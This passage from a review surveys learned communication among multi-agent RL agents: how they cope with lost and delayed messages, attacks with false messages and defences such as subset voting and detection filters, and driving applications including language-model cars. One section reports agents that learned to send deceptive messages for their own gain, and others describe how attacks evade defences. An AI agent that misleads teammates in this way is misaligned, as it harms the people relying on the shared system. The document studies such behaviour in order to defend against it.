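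In the runs the paper illustrates, four agents reached their goals without colliding when communication was off for 75% of the steps, but only one did when it was off for 95%. Across 50 random runs per condition, the success rate declined smoothly as outages increased. The same policy also steered four real robots past each other, but the outage tests were only in simulation.

Koirala and Campbell credit the robustness entirely to the planning method, because training included no dropped messages. But one of their training losses teaches the policy to plan from a special "no message" input, so the policy was trained to plan without messages. The paper also does not specify whether the silent steps were scattered or consecutive. If they were scattered, an agent with 75% of its steps silent still received messages every four steps on average, which is much easier to handle than one long outage.

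### What the remedies cost

*Message-Dropout* (Kim, Cho and Sung, 2019) introduced a technique that replaces a random share of received messages with zeros during training. In a game where six or eight pursuers surround two evaders, dropping 20% to 30% of messages worked best. It improved results even on a perfect channel because the agents had fewer inputs to learn from at once. When half of the links failed after training, these agents caught more evaders than agents trained with every message or with none, but agents trained without messages did better when all the links failed. The messages in these tests were raw observations, so the results are only indirect evidence about learned codes.

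The right dropout rate depends on the task. A rate of 80% protected agents in Adversary, but in another task from the same paper it reduced the reward on a perfect channel from 51.0 to 38.0. *Centralized Training with Hybrid Execution in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), whose agents predict the observations they fail to receive, treats dropout as a setting to tune for each task. If engineers know what the real channel is like, imitating it works better than dropping messages at random. In one navigation task, imitating the channel improved the full method's reward from −127.6 to −98.0. However, a policy trained for one factory's radio channel may need retraining when the machines are moved.

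If messages carry timestamps, a receiver can give older messages less weight. Adding Bansal and Gangwani's 16-bit timestamp to one of Farooq and Iqbal's 4-bit messages would make it five times as long. A 4-bit counter would be enough if no message were more than 15 steps late. Both the timestamp and the counter fail if the agents' clocks drift apart.

The weighting rule also affects how much a receiver relies on old messages. Bansal and Gangwani divide a fixed total weight among the messages. If one message is new and another is five steps old, they get weights of 0.82 and 0.18. If both are five steps old, each gets 0.5, and a single old message gets full weight. Song and colleagues instead multiply each message's weight by a discount for every step of delay, without rescaling the weights to a fixed total. When every message is late, they all lose weight, which is safer if the receiver can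 manage on its own observations.

An earlier system, DACOM, learns how long to wait for messages before acting. Waiting slows its reactions, and a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres during a 100-millisecond wait. Song and colleagues point out that DACOM also assumes every delay is shorter than one decision step.

To handle delays, a sender can describe what it expects to be true when its message arrives. Gao and colleagues' agents predict their own future observations, and removing this prediction step hurt performance more than removing any other part of the method. Predicting up to the maximum delay helped, but predicting twice as far made results worse because prediction errors accumulated.

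Song and colleagues train each message to predict the sender's next few actions, and add a loss that keeps successive messages similar so that old ones stay useful. They report that their agents, though trained without message delays, perform well under fixed and varying delays. Gao and colleagues' version did poorly in their tests, possibly because they had to reimplement the method. Because the loss discourages messages from changing quickly, the method also seems poorly suited to announcing emergency braking.

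Designers can represent a missing message with an input that differs from every real message, and decide what the agent should do when it receives that input. In *Correcting Experience Replay for Multi-Agent Communication* (2020), an agent that lost 25% of its messages still learned its task well. The paper suggests that the agent kept moving towards its current target whenever no message arrived, which works most of the time.

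Continuing is not always safe. In Koirala and Campbell's four-agent tests, a version without communication succeeded only 31% of the time and ended in collisions the other 69%, while the full system succeeded 97% of the time. Stopping might have prevented many of these collisions, but a stopped car can block a junction, and a drone may be unable to stop in the air.

In gated protocols, receivers also cannot distinguish an agent with nothing to report from one with a broken radio, because both send nothing. A short signal at regular intervals would let receivers tell them apart, but would use some of the bandwidth that the gate saved.

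### Gradual or sudden failure

How performance declines can depend on the fault. In AgentComm-Bench, navigation performance fell steadily as bandwidth shrank, but it dropped sharply once data had gone eight steps without being refreshed.

An average success rate can hide whether a team fails gradually or suddenly as delays grow. Suppose team A's success rate falls steadily from 100% with no delay to zero at ten steps, while team B's stays at 100% up to five steps and then drops to zero. Averaged over delays from zero to ten steps, both score about 50%. Team B may still be the better choice for a factory where engineers can keep delays below five steps, because it would succeed every time. If delays might exceed five steps, team B could fail without warning.

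A success rate can also fall smoothly even though individual agents fail suddenly. Each of Koirala and Campbell's agents either reaches its goal or does not, so a gradual fall in the rate means that complete failures are becoming more common. Averages can also obscure individual results when episodes or training runs vary widely. The mean of 75.9 for Tag on a perfect channel has a standard deviation of 65.3, so it describes few individual results well. The same is true of the means in Chauhan and Bera's partly coupled arena.

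A more useful test for a vehicle would vary the length of a single outage, start it at the worst moment, and count collisions separately from delays. It would also need many more runs. If 50 runs produce no collisions, the true collision rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. With 30 runs, it could be almost 10%.

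## Tests with false or hostile messages, and the defences

A faulty radio link loses or delays true messages. A message can also arrive complete and on time but be false, and a receiver trained only with honest teammates has not learned to discount false messages.

### Where false messages come from

A receiver can get the same false message for four different reasons, and the remedies differ. For example, a car with a dirty camera may report an empty road by mistake. An attacker who has taken control of a car can make it send the same report even though its camera works, or an attacker can change the car's message on the way to the receiver. Without any attacker, a car trained to maximise only its own reward may learn to send false reports because they clear the road ahead of it.

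| Source of the false message | Does authentication expose it? | Does the sender have the true information? |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty sensor | No | No |
| Compromised teammate | No | Usually |
| Message altered in transit | Yes | Yes |
| Self-interested teammate | No | Yes |

Encryption stops outsiders from reading a message. Authentication lets the receiver verify who sent it and that nobody has changed it since. Neither can show that the content is true. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, point out that an attacker can hack an agent and alter its messages before it sends them. These messages would pass every check on the sender's identity.

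Authentication is still useful because it reveals whether a message was changed in transit and stops one attacker from posing as several teammates. But it adds a large overhead to very short learned codes. A common type of digital signature takes 512 bits, so signing one of Farooq and Iqbal's 4-bit messages would make it 129 times as long.

### An agent that learned to mislead

Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, showed that agents can learn to send false messages without anyone training them to deceive. They first trained cooperative teams with learned messages on three grid tasks. In two of them, six agents earn reward for each cell that no agent has visited. In the third, 16 agents must reach their own goals without blocking each other. They then replaced one agent with a new one and trained it to maximise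 only its own reward, while the others' policies stayed fixed. The table gives average returns per agent.

| Task | Team before | Team, newcomer silent | Team, newcomer sending | Newcomer, silent | Newcomer, sending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering a grid | 67.1 | 58.6 | 45.6 | 45.5 | 103.7 |
| Covering one half of a grid | 52.9 | 47.5 | 34.8 | 27.6 | 90.9 |
| Reaching goals | 29.1 | 28.0 | 8.9 | 17.8 | 37.7 |

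Sending messages more than doubled the newcomer's return in all three tasks. The misled teams did worse in each task than cooperative teams that did not communicate, which scored 63.2, 38.9 and 22.4.

To find out what the messages contained, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a network to reconstruct a cooperative agent's observation from its message. When they applied it to the newcomer's messages, the reconstructed maps of visited cells did not match what the newcomer had seen. The receivers' estimates of which cells the team had covered also became wrong, which suggests that the newcomer was not just using a different code. The researchers could recognise the false maps because the simulator gave them the true ones, which a teammate would not have.

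The newcomer gained from its messages only when the agents competed for something. In a version where they worked in physically separate areas, its messages made no difference. Vehicles compete for road space at a junction, so those from rival companies could have the same incentive.

When the team resumed training alongside the newcomer, the team's return in the first task recovered to 60.8 and the newcomer's fell to 32.9. This result is encouraging, but the experiment did not test what happens when both sides keep adapting, and a fleet already on the road may be unable to retrain.

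### Complete observations and a small vocabulary under attack

In *Finding the Weakest Link*, Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026) attacked two communication systems that had no defences. In one, agents sent each other their complete observations, so training did not determine what the messages meant. In the other, agents used RIAL to learn a vocabulary of four symbols. The attacker knew the agents' networks and could change messages to one agent at a time.

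The largest test was a Traffic Junction task with four junctions and up to 20 cars. The table shows average collisions per episode.

| System | No attack | Worst result under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Complete observations, small junction | 0.01 | 1.64 |
| RIAL, small junction | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Complete observations, large junction | 0.14 | 22.0 |
| RIAL, large junction | 0.16 | 0.67 |

The figure of 22 comes from attacks on about three quarters of the steps. Attacks on about a quarter still caused up to 13.6 collisions.

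In the large task, the attacks changed the receiving car's action in at least 96% of attacked steps when cars shared observations, and in at most 21% with RIAL. Counting changed actions is a poor way to measure danger, however, because a changed action often did no harm. Some attacks changed the action every time and left collisions at 0.15 to 0.22, presumably because it made little difference at those moments whether the car braked or drove on.

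The spacing of the symbols may explain part of RIAL's advantage. Each symbol was a pair of numbers, such as (1, 1) or (1, −1), and the closest symbols were a distance of 2 apart. The attacker could move a message by at most 1, which is halfway to the nearest other symbol. But if an observation marks an empty cell with 0 and an occupied one with 1, the same change is enough to make an empty cell appear to contain a car.

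The experiment therefore probably restricted the attacker more with RIAL. Someone who controls a digital link could replace one valid symbol with another, however far apart the two are. Sun and colleagues raise a similar objection to defences designed for small changes, because replacing one word in a sentence can be a large numerical change and still look normal. Standen and colleagues suggest that receivers round each message to the nearest valid symbol. With symbols 2 apart, this would undo every change smaller than 1, but an attacker could still substitute whole symbols.

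The two kinds of message also differ in length, which could favour either system. A longer message gives the attacker more numbers to alter, but a change of fixed size may be small compared with the whole message.

RIAL's cars may also have relied less on their messages. False messages can't affect a car that ignores them, and RIAL has often failed to learn a useful code. The RIAL team collided about as rarely as the team that shared everything, so either four symbols were enough or the cars could mostly avoid collisions without messages. Testing a team that sent no messages, or measuring the messages' causal influence, could have distinguished these explanations, but the comparison did neither.

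RIAL was also more vulnerable in a navigation task with three agents, where an average of 1.85 agents reached the goal without an attack and 1.47 under the worst one. Some attacks raised the average to 2.4. Standen and colleagues acknowledge that this should not happen to well-trained agents.

These results suggest that learned protocols are not always more brittle, since the messages with a fixed meaning did far more damage. But the receivers in both systems were trained networks, so the test does not compare learned agents with engineered ones. Song and colleagues, whose readable messages combine fixed vectors, found the opposite ranking. In one version of the Hallway task, the weakest attack reduced the success rate of CroMAC, a learned-message system designed for robustness, from 99.3% to 16.2%. With the readable messages, the success rate stayed at 92.7% or higher under every attack.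 The readable messages were less robust in StarCraft, where the strongest attack lowered their win rate in one battle from 79.0% to 25.1%.

Valid messages lie far apart in both RIAL's symbols and the readable vectors, so a limited change seldom turns one into another. This spacing may matter more than whether people designed the code or agents learned it in training. The explanation is tentative because the two studies used different tasks and attacks.

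### Voting over subsets of messages

Sun and colleagues' defence, the Ablated Message Ensemble (AME), does not need to identify the false messages. It works as follows:

1. During training, each agent sees only a random subset of its messages at every step, such as two out of nine, and learns to act on those. All the messages are honest at this stage.
2. In use, the agent runs the trained policy once for each possible subset and gets a suggested action from each run.
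3. If the possible actions form a short list, such as gas and brake, the agent takes the one with the most votes. If an action is a number, such as a speed, it takes the median.

In a team of 10, each agent receives nine messages, which form

$$\binom{9}{2}=36$$

subsets of two. Suppose two of the senders lie. The seven honest messages form $\binom{7}{2}=21$ clean subsets, and the other 15 subsets contain at least one lie. Now put the 36 suggested speeds in order. The median lies between the 18th and the 19th. Since only 15 suggestions can be contaminated, at least three of the lowest 18 and three of the highest 18 come from clean subsets. The median therefore has honest suggestions on both sides. If clean subsets suggest speeds between 40 and 50 km/h, the car will drive at between 40 and 50 km/h, whatever the liars send.

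With three liars, only $\binom{6}{2}=15$ subsets are clean. The 21 contaminated ones could fill all the places from the 16th upwards, including the two in the middle, so the liars could set the speed and the guarantee lapses. In general, the median is safe from takeover if

$$\binom{N-1-C}{k}>\frac12\binom{N-1}{k},$$

where $N$ is the number of agents, $C$ the number of liars and $k$ the size of the subsets. With nine messages, single-message subsets tolerate four liars and subsets of three tolerate only one. Smaller subsets are safer but leave the policy with less information to act on.

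In a vote, the winning action must have the support of at least one clean subset if it gets more votes than there are contaminated subsets. With two liars, it needs at least 16 of the 36 votes, and with three, at least 22. An agent can count the votes at every step, so engineers could have it switch to a cautious fallback whenever the count is too low. They would first have to decide how many liars to allow for.

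Sun and colleagues tested AME on a food-collecting game with nine agents and a simulation in which ten distributors restock goods for 300 buyers. An attacker tried to mislead one chosen agent. When one or two other agents sent it false messages, the chosen agent earned about as much as without an attack. With three, where the guarantee no longer applied, it still did better than undefended agents. Each result is an average over five seeds.

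It also did better than agents trained against attackers. Adversarial training helped little here because the attacker could change messages without limit. Undefended and adversarially trained agents sometimes did worse than agents with no messages.

Most of this evidence concerns engineered messages, because the agents in both main tests followed fixed protocols. Agents used learned messages only in a supplementary experiment, where each saw parts of a handwritten digit and they classified it together. AME kept their accuracy high under attack, but classifying digits is very different from controlling vehicles.

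### What a vote can suppress

AME works only if honest messages overlap in content. Suppose nine cars report to a tenth, and only one of the nine can see a truck behind the corner building. Its warning appears in 8 of the 36 subsets. If the other 28 all suggest driving on, the tenth car drives on even though every message was honest, because this kind of vote cannot distinguish a true warning sent by only one car from a false one.

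The guarantee still holds in this example, because honest subsets did suggest driving on. It ensures that an action has support from honest subsets, but not that the action is safe. Similarly, the guarantee for reward is that a team under attack will earn at least as much as its policy would with honest messages and the worst possible choice of subsets.

Song and colleagues' results show that AME can perform badly when every message matters. They added it to an existing communication system and tested it on two versions of Hallway, where the agents must finish together. Even without an attack, the team succeeded in only 5.3% of episodes in one version and 3.6% in the other. With AME, an agent considers only some of its teammates' positions at a time, so it cannot tell whether everyone is ready.

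Taking a median creates another problem. If some honest subsets suggest steering left around an obstacle and others suggest steering right, the median may point straight at it. Sun and colleagues acknowledge such cases and bound the return that an agent can lose by

$$\frac{\epsilon_R+\gamma V_{\max}\,\epsilon_P}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_P$ measure how much the immediate reward and the next-state probabilities can differ between actions in the honest range, and $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, $V_{\max}$ can be as high as 100. If $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_P$ are both 0.01, the bound is also 100. Like the bound on delay, it is too loose at realistic values to be much use in practice.

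The defence also requires that fewer than half of the messages be false. Sun and colleagues argue that this is realistic because hacking each link takes effort. It is less realistic when all the senders share a fault, such as a bad software update to every car of one model. Small groups also have little protection. When three cars meet at a crossing, each receives two messages, so the method cannot tolerate even one false message.

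In a large team, there are too many subsets for the agent to use them all. Thirty messages form 142,506 subsets of five, so the agent would have to sample some of them, and the guarantee would hold only with a certain probability. If that probability were 99.9% at each step and the steps were independent, the guarantee would hold throughout a 1,000-step journey only 37% of the time.

### Detecting and repairing false messages

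Another approach is to detect false messages and correct them. Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, trained a filter with two parts. A detector estimates the probability that each message is false, and a second network replaces suspicious messages with its estimate of the original. Both parts learn in a simulator, where the training software has labels for the false messages and a copy of their original contents.

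The researchers made one randomly chosen agent malicious. It kept acting normally and changed only its messages. In two predator-and-prey tasks, CommNet teams lost 40% and 33% of their return, and the filter restored most of the lost return. The table shows the success rates of TarMAC teams in Traffic Junction.

| | Easy version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.9% | 94.9% |
| Attack | 87.2% | 88.8% |
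| Attack and filter | 96.4% | 93.2% |

In the hard version, results under attack varied by seven or eight percentage points across five runs, so the filter's benefit there is uncertain.

Attackers could also easily get around the filter. When Xue and colleagues let the attacker continue learning against it, the CommNet teams' returns fell again, by about 30% and 20%. The researchers then trained attackers and filters in turn, so that each new filter had to cope with a range of earlier attackers. This made training much longer and improved the defended return by only 2% to 11% in the CommNet and StarCraft tasks.

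Repair also requires that some of the true message survive. In these experiments it did, because the malicious agents blended false content with their true messages or added it to them. If an attacker invented the whole message, or if a broken sensor had never registered the truck, the repair network's output would be only a guess.

*Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* (2023) proposes a system in which each receiver estimates how reliable the messages it gets are, instead of reconstructing them. Receivers must still recognise unreliable messages, and a more recent test on traffic lights suggests that this is hard.

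*BARD-MARL* (Murimi, 2026) tested ways to detect faulty or hostile agents among simulated traffic lights that communicate through a learned network. The detectors ranked the lights by suspicion, using each light's behaviour and pattern of communication. A detector's score is the probability that it ranks a random bad agent above a random good one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Averaged over all attacks, the main version scored 0.581 with 25 lights and 0.727 with 100.

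With 100 lights, the detector scored 0.905 on lights stuck in one phase and 0.889 on hostile lights that acted together, but only 0.571 on lights that received inverted sensor readings and 0.541 on those that received noisy ones. It could therefore find lights that behaved strangely, but could barely find lights that behaved normally on bad information. Another version scored 0.752 on inverted readings with 25 lights but 0.388, worse than chance, with 100, so success on a small network may not carry over to a larger one.

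The detector did best when 10 of the 100 traffic lights were bad and it was given the number to flag. About eight of the ten lights it flagged were bad, but an operator would not know in advance how many to flag. Cutting flagged lights off from the network did not reliably help, and in one condition it made traffic significantly worse.

### Training that spreads reliance across links

A team is easier to disrupt if most of its communication passes through a few links. In *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that 30% of the links carried nearly 70% of the communication in T2MAC, a system whose agents choose whom to talk to. Their remedy, DMAC, adds an opponent that blocks links during training. The opponent gets more reward when the team does badly and less when it blocks many links, so it learns to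 block the important ones, and the team has to learn to manage without them.

The table shows how often T2MAC teams completed their tasks when an attacker had learned which false messages did the most harm.

| | StarCraft | Traffic Junction |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, original training | 81.2% | 91.7% |
| Attack, no defence | 27.8% | 45.8% |
| Attack, AME | 37.6% | 50.8% |
| Attack, detection and repair | 33.2% | 47.4% |
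| Attack, DMAC | 60.4% | 70.4% |

DMAC also slightly improved results without an attack, to 83.7% and 93.8%. In StarCraft, the busiest link carried less traffic than before and the quietest carried almost twice as much, while the average hardly changed. The method's success is somewhat surprising, because the opponent in training only removes messages, whereas the attacker in the test falsifies them. An agent that has learned not to depend on any single teammate may cope better with false messages as well as missing ones.

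AME did much worse here than in Sun and colleagues' tests. T2MAC's agents communicate selectively, so their messages may overlap less, leaving less shared information for a vote to use. The team that developed DMAC produced the ranking, which could change with another attacker because DMAC offers no guarantee. Even with DMAC, the cars under attack failed in about 30% of Traffic Junction episodes.

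### Newer guarantees

Two guarantees from 2026 protect agents while they learn together, but do not cover the messages agents send while doing a task after training. Lee and Panagou (2026), in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, consider agents that exchange value estimates over links that an attacker may corrupt. Each agent also receives its neighbours' information through other neighbours and compares the copies. Lee and Panagou prove that all the agents still reach the optimal values with probability 1 if the network has enough of these alternative routes. Designers can check that condition efficiently before they build the network.

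*Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same idea and explains that discarding extreme values is not enough, because false values within the accepted range remain and can push learning steadily in one direction. AME's median has a similar weakness. If honest suggestions run from 40 to 50 km/h, two lying agents may be able to keep the car close to 50 km/h for the whole journey without breaking the guarantee.

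Comparing copies of task messages during use could also expose a message that someone altered on one link, though it would add traffic and delay. It would not help if the sender itself is lying or has a broken sensor, because every copy would contain the same false report.

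## Evidence from driving

Cars on public roads already send each other safety messages using engineered protocols. Most tests of learned protocols for driving have been in simulators, though some simulators are much more realistic than Traffic Junction.

### What connected cars send today

In the United States, the engineering association SAE publishes the standard message set, built around a "basic safety message" about a car's position and movement. The European standards institute ETSI defines a similar message that cars send regularly, and a separate one for hazards. *Vehicle Communication Strategies for Simulated Highway Driving* (Resnick, Kulikov and colleagues, 2018) adapted a US government proposal for such messages to a simulator. Its version has 21 numbers, which give the message's number and time, the car's identity, position, speed, direction, acceleration, recent path, steering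 angle and size, and whether the car is braking hard.

People also decide when a car sends a warning. In 2025, the industry body that writes common specifications for Europe added triggering conditions for warnings about wrong-way and unresponsive drivers, according to the CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium's *Looking proudly back at 2025 and enthusiastically forward to 2026*.

Volkswagen had built 2.3 million cars with this technology in Europe by late 2025, according to *45.000 fewer crashes. It starts with a signal* (2025), a post by CARIAD, the group's software company. The cars exchange warnings and positions over distances of up to 800 metres, and the optional cruise control can slow down for the end of a traffic jam that is still out of sight. In April 2026, Traffic Technology Today reported a Toyota engineer's figure of 2.5 million equipped vehicles on European roads. If the two figures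 count the same kind of vehicle, about nine in ten come from one manufacturer, so even the engineered standard has had limited use between cars of different brands.

Deployment elsewhere is at an earlier stage. In China, fewer than 30 mass-production models had the technology and vehicle penetration was around 4% in 2025, according to TechInsights' *China C-V2X* (2026). The United States is switching to a cellular radio system, and the FCC, its communications regulator, requires roadside units that use the older system to stop operating by December 14, 2026. Atlanta got the country's first "Day One Deployment District" for the new system only in September 2025, according to an announcement by the industry association 5GAA.

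None of these accounts mentions a learned protocol in use on roads. A company could be testing one privately, but it would be hard to introduce on public roads. USDOT's *Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Technology* (2024), a US transport department briefing, says that a car must be able to communicate with cars from other manufacturers and with roadside equipment in every state. Separately trained fleets would probably fail to meet this requirement, for the same reason agents fail in cross-play.

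Engineered messages have also been tested on real roads. In a Wyoming pilot, about 320 trucks, patrol vehicles and snowplows exchanged messages on a highway with severe winter weather. The share of vehicles travelling within 10 mph of the speed limit rose from 58.9% to 66.4%. In Cleveland, alerts about pedestrians cut bus drivers' reaction times from 1.6 to 1.3 seconds. These changes in driver behaviour may or may not lead to fewer crashes.

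The figure in CARIAD's headline, about 45,000, is less reliable. It is the total number of rear-end collisions with injuries in Germany in 2024. The simulation study that CARIAD cites estimates that partial braking triggered by messages could prevent 80% of these, or about 36,000.

### A simulated highway

Resnick and colleagues compared no communication, an engineered protocol and two learned protocols. Twelve cars, all controlled by copies of one policy, had to reach their highway exits without crashing. A car scored 60 for reaching its exit, −60 for missing it or crashing, and −0.5 for every step. Each car sensed its surroundings with lidar, which measures distances with laser beams, and fog shortened the lidar's range. The table shows the share of cars that reached their exits.

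| Training | Test | Silence | Engineered messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun only | Sun | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Sun only | Fog | 83.0% | 88.8% |
| Some fog | Sun | 79.5% | 91.0% |
| Some fog | Fog | 70.3% | 85.7% |

For cars trained in sunshine, messages made almost no difference until fog reduced what the cars could see. The size of the fog effect is uncertain, however, because the reported figures seem inconsistent. Resnick and colleagues explain that only 10% of episodes in the fog test were foggy. The sunny episodes alone should then have contributed 83.7 points to the silent cars' score, but their score for the whole test was 83.0%.

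The paper also concludes that the protocol would let cars go faster, but in its results, successful cars took 8% to 12% more steps with messages than without in all four conditions. Some of the safety gain may come from slower driving.

Resnick and colleagues tested two learned protocols. In the first, each car sent a fixed number of unnamed values, and in the second, it chose which of the engineered fields to include. They expected the first to beat the engineered protocol and the second to at least match it. Neither did better than the engineered protocol, and the cars often spent whole episodes turning in one place. Resnick and colleagues describe these runs as preliminary and give no figures for them.

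Cars with engineered messages had the same reward and learned to drive, so the result with learned messages looks like another failure to discover a useful protocol. The message values had no preset meaning, and the senders learned from reward which ones to send, as if they were extra actions, much as in RIAL. A method that passes gradients from receiver to sender might have worked better.

### A junction with a faulty channel

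In a 2024 workshop paper, *CAV Unsignalised Intersection Crossing with Unreliable Emergent Communication*, Kontogiorgis and Bouroche tested four learned protocols on the easy version of Traffic Junction. The cars trained on a perfect channel and were then tested with noise or lost messages. Random noise had little effect. For example, CommNet's success rate fell from 99.8% to 99.4% at the highest noise level.

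Lost messages did more harm. When the software dropped whole messages with a probability of 30%, CommNet's success rate fell to 95.2%. The paper describes this as a degradation of 4.57%, but the share of episodes with a collision rose about 20-fold, from 0.23% to 4.8%.

TarMAC seemed to be the most robust, with a success rate of 91.42% on a perfect channel and 91.41% with a combination of message losses. Kontogiorgis and Bouroche suggest that its architecture may protect it. TarMAC may also have made little use of its messages, which would explain why it did worst on the perfect channel. The experiment didn't include a team that sent no messages, which would have helped to separate these explanations. It also used only one training run per method, so the ranking of the four methods could easily change if training were repeated.

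### Cars that announce their intentions

*IntNet* (Parada, Yu and Angeloudis, 2025) tested learned messages under more demanding conditions, in a simulator with lanes, realistic vehicle movement and simulated human drivers. Each car communicates twice before every decision. It first sends a learned encoding of what it senses and the probabilities it gave to its possible actions at the previous step. It then predicts what it will observe over the next two steps and sends the action probabilities it expects to have. A learned scheduler selects which cars exchange messages, and the receiving cars use attention to weight the messages.

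The announced intentions are easier to interpret than most learned messages. Each number is the probability of a named action, such as accelerating or changing to the left lane, so an engineer can read it without a decoder.

The table shows the share of test episodes in which every communicating car reached its destination. MAGIC is an earlier system that also learns whom to talk to. Each result comes from three training runs and 100 test episodes.

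| Method | Highway | Intersection | Lane merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 62.6% | 65.3% | 10.3% |
| IC3Net | 59.5% | 70.7% | 10.5% |
| CommNet | 64.1% | 41.0% | 26.3% |
| MAGIC | 77.6% | 75.4% | 66.1% |
| IntNet | 97.1% | 89.7% | 93.2% |

IntNet outperformed the other methods by a wide margin, especially in lane merging, where cars most need to know what the others are about to do. CommNet did much worse at the intersection than agents that didn't communicate, so adding a learned communication channel can also make driving worse.

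It is less certain that the intentions caused IntNet's lead. Parada and colleagues did not test IntNet without them, and had no engineered protocol to compare it with, such as one in which cars announce a planned lane change. The reward may also have held back the other methods in lane merging. Collisions there were weighted −1, compared with −5 in the other two scenarios, and those methods often learned to drive faster at the expense of safety.

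Parada and colleagues also measured how often episodes at the intersection included a collision. With four communicating cars, 1.1% of IntNet's episodes did, compared with 2.2% of IC3Net's. With ten cars, the rates were 5.2% and 15.4%. In about 29% of the four-car episodes with IC3Net, at least one car failed to arrive, in most cases probably because time ran out. IntNet's advantage with four cars therefore comes more from keeping traffic moving than from preventing crashes. At a rate of 1.1%, a group of cars that met this way ten times a day would still have a collision about every nine days.

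The scheduler used 41% of the possible links without lowering the success rate. But every message arrived on time, and Parada and colleagues leave delays and lost messages to future work. Their cars could communicate over only 60 metres, while their sensors reached 80. The messages could reveal intentions or a car hidden behind another, but they gave no earlier warning of something far down the road. Such warnings are a main use of Volkswagen's 800-metre system.

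### Sharing what cars see

Cooperative perception is probably the closest that learned messages have come to practical use. Cars share what they sense so that each can detect objects blocked from its own view. They could send raw sensor data, which takes a lot of bandwidth, or a list of detected objects, which omits anything the sender failed to recognise. Many systems instead send learned features, which the sender's neural network computes partway through detection.

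These features often form a grid over the surroundings, with a vector of unlabeled numbers for each cell. The receiver shifts the grid to its own viewpoint, merges it with its own features and completes the detection. If two cars each pick up a faint trace of the same pedestrian, the merged features may be enough to detect a person neither car would have detected alone.

*CoopReflect* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Coopernaut, a system that drives using learned features from other cars' lidar. In three simulated scenarios where something blocked a driver's view, Coopernaut succeeded in 90.5%, 80.7% and 80.7% of cases and collided in 4.5%, 17.7% and 18.1%. The results do not include a version of Coopernaut without communication, so they cannot show how much the shared features helped.

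Researchers can also evaluate cooperative perception on recordings from real roads, which include the noise and gaps of real sensors. Recordings are a good test of whether cars detect more objects together, but they cannot show how traffic would have reacted if the receiving car had driven differently.

Cui and colleagues point out that cars benefit only if they use the same learned representation, and that separately trained networks would not share one. An object list avoids this problem because "truck" can have a fixed code.

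To place the objects a sender reports, the receiver has to know the sender's position and heading. If the heading is wrong by one degree, an object 50 metres away shifts by about 0.9 metres. USDOT says telling lanes apart requires accuracy better than 1.5 metres, so this error alone would use up more than half the margin. Tall buildings also disturb satellite positioning, often at the city junctions where cars most need help seeing around corners. Engineered messages have the same problem, but when a message states a position explicitly, the receiver can compare it directly with its own measurements.

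An attacker who controls a sender could add features that look like a car on an empty road, or remove the features of a real car. In Bansal and Gangwani's shared map, a single false detection was enough to add a nonexistent object. The receiver can check a report against its own sensors only where the two cars' views overlap, but the most valuable reports are about places the receiver can't see.

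### Messages in English

Cars with different internal representations could still interpret each other's messages if they communicated in a human language. In *Towards Natural Language Communication for Cooperative Autonomous Driving via Self-Play*, Cui, Tang and colleagues (2025) let language models control simulated cars and send each other messages in English. *CoopReflect* extends this work. Every half second of simulated time, each model receives a description of its surroundings, chooses a command such as "slow down" and writes a message.

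The models learn without changing their parameters. After a failure caused by poor cooperation, they discuss what went wrong, and one of them proposes a strategy for the whole group. Each model then writes down its own part of the strategy and some general lessons, which are added to its instructions for later episodes. This is a form of centralised training with decentralised execution.

Cui and colleagues tested six scenarios, each with three random seeds. In the first three rows of the table, other vehicles can report what a driver cannot see. In the other three, the cars have to resolve conflicting plans. The silent column gives the best result of three methods that don't use messages.

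| Scenario | Success, silent | Success, CoopReflect | Collisions, CoopReflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking with a blocked view | 4.4% | 94.4% | 1.1% |
| Red light | 6.7% | 93.3% | 0.0% |
| Left turn | 35.6% | 92.2% | 6.7% |
| Overtaking by agreement | 36.7% | 95.6% | 3.3% |
| Highway merge | 84.4% | 93.3% | 6.7% |
| Highway exit | 67.2% | 81.1% | 18.3% |

Messages clearly help when a driver lacks information that another vehicle has. On the highway, the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Untrained models did worse at the exit with messages (46.7%) than without (66.1%).

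Cui and colleagues did not test CoopReflect without messages, so the discussions may account for some of its success. If two cars agree after a crash that the one on the ramp will always give way, they no longer need messages to merge safely. Switching off the cars' radios after the discussions and then testing the cars would show how much the messages add.

The comparison with Coopernaut is also uneven. Coopernaut worked from lidar data, while a program gave the language models accurate descriptions of everything in their line of sight, so they did not have to detect objects themselves. On the other hand, most of the experiments used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so the poor results without training may be weak evidence about current models.

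### Readability and speed

The original models took about 10 seconds per decision. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a car travels 300 metres in that time. The results in the table were possible only because the simulation paused while the models made each decision.

Cui and colleagues then trained a much smaller model, DistilGPT2, to imitate successful episodes from all six scenarios. This process, called distillation, cut the average decision time to between 0.14 and 0.45 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor. In situations designed to cause accidents, the small model succeeded 83.3% to 100% of the time. It had no collisions in four scenarios, but a 10% collision rate when overtaking by agreement. It was also too cautious when overtaking was safe.

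A car at highway speed travels 15 metres in half a second. A warning requires two decisions, because the sender has to write the message before the receiver can respond. If each takes half a second, the receiving car travels 30 metres before it starts to brake, even if the radio adds no delay. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully accounted for delays or for cars making decisions at different times.

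Longer messages took longer to produce. Negotiation messages averaged 28 to 59 bytes and took at most 0.20 seconds. Descriptions of hidden traffic averaged 223 to 298 bytes and took at least 0.38 seconds. The longest average is roughly 50 words, which would take a person more than 10 seconds to read at four words per second. Messages this long may help an investigator after an accident, but a driver could not use them in an emergency. The paper notes that its messages have not yet been shortened for people to use while driving.

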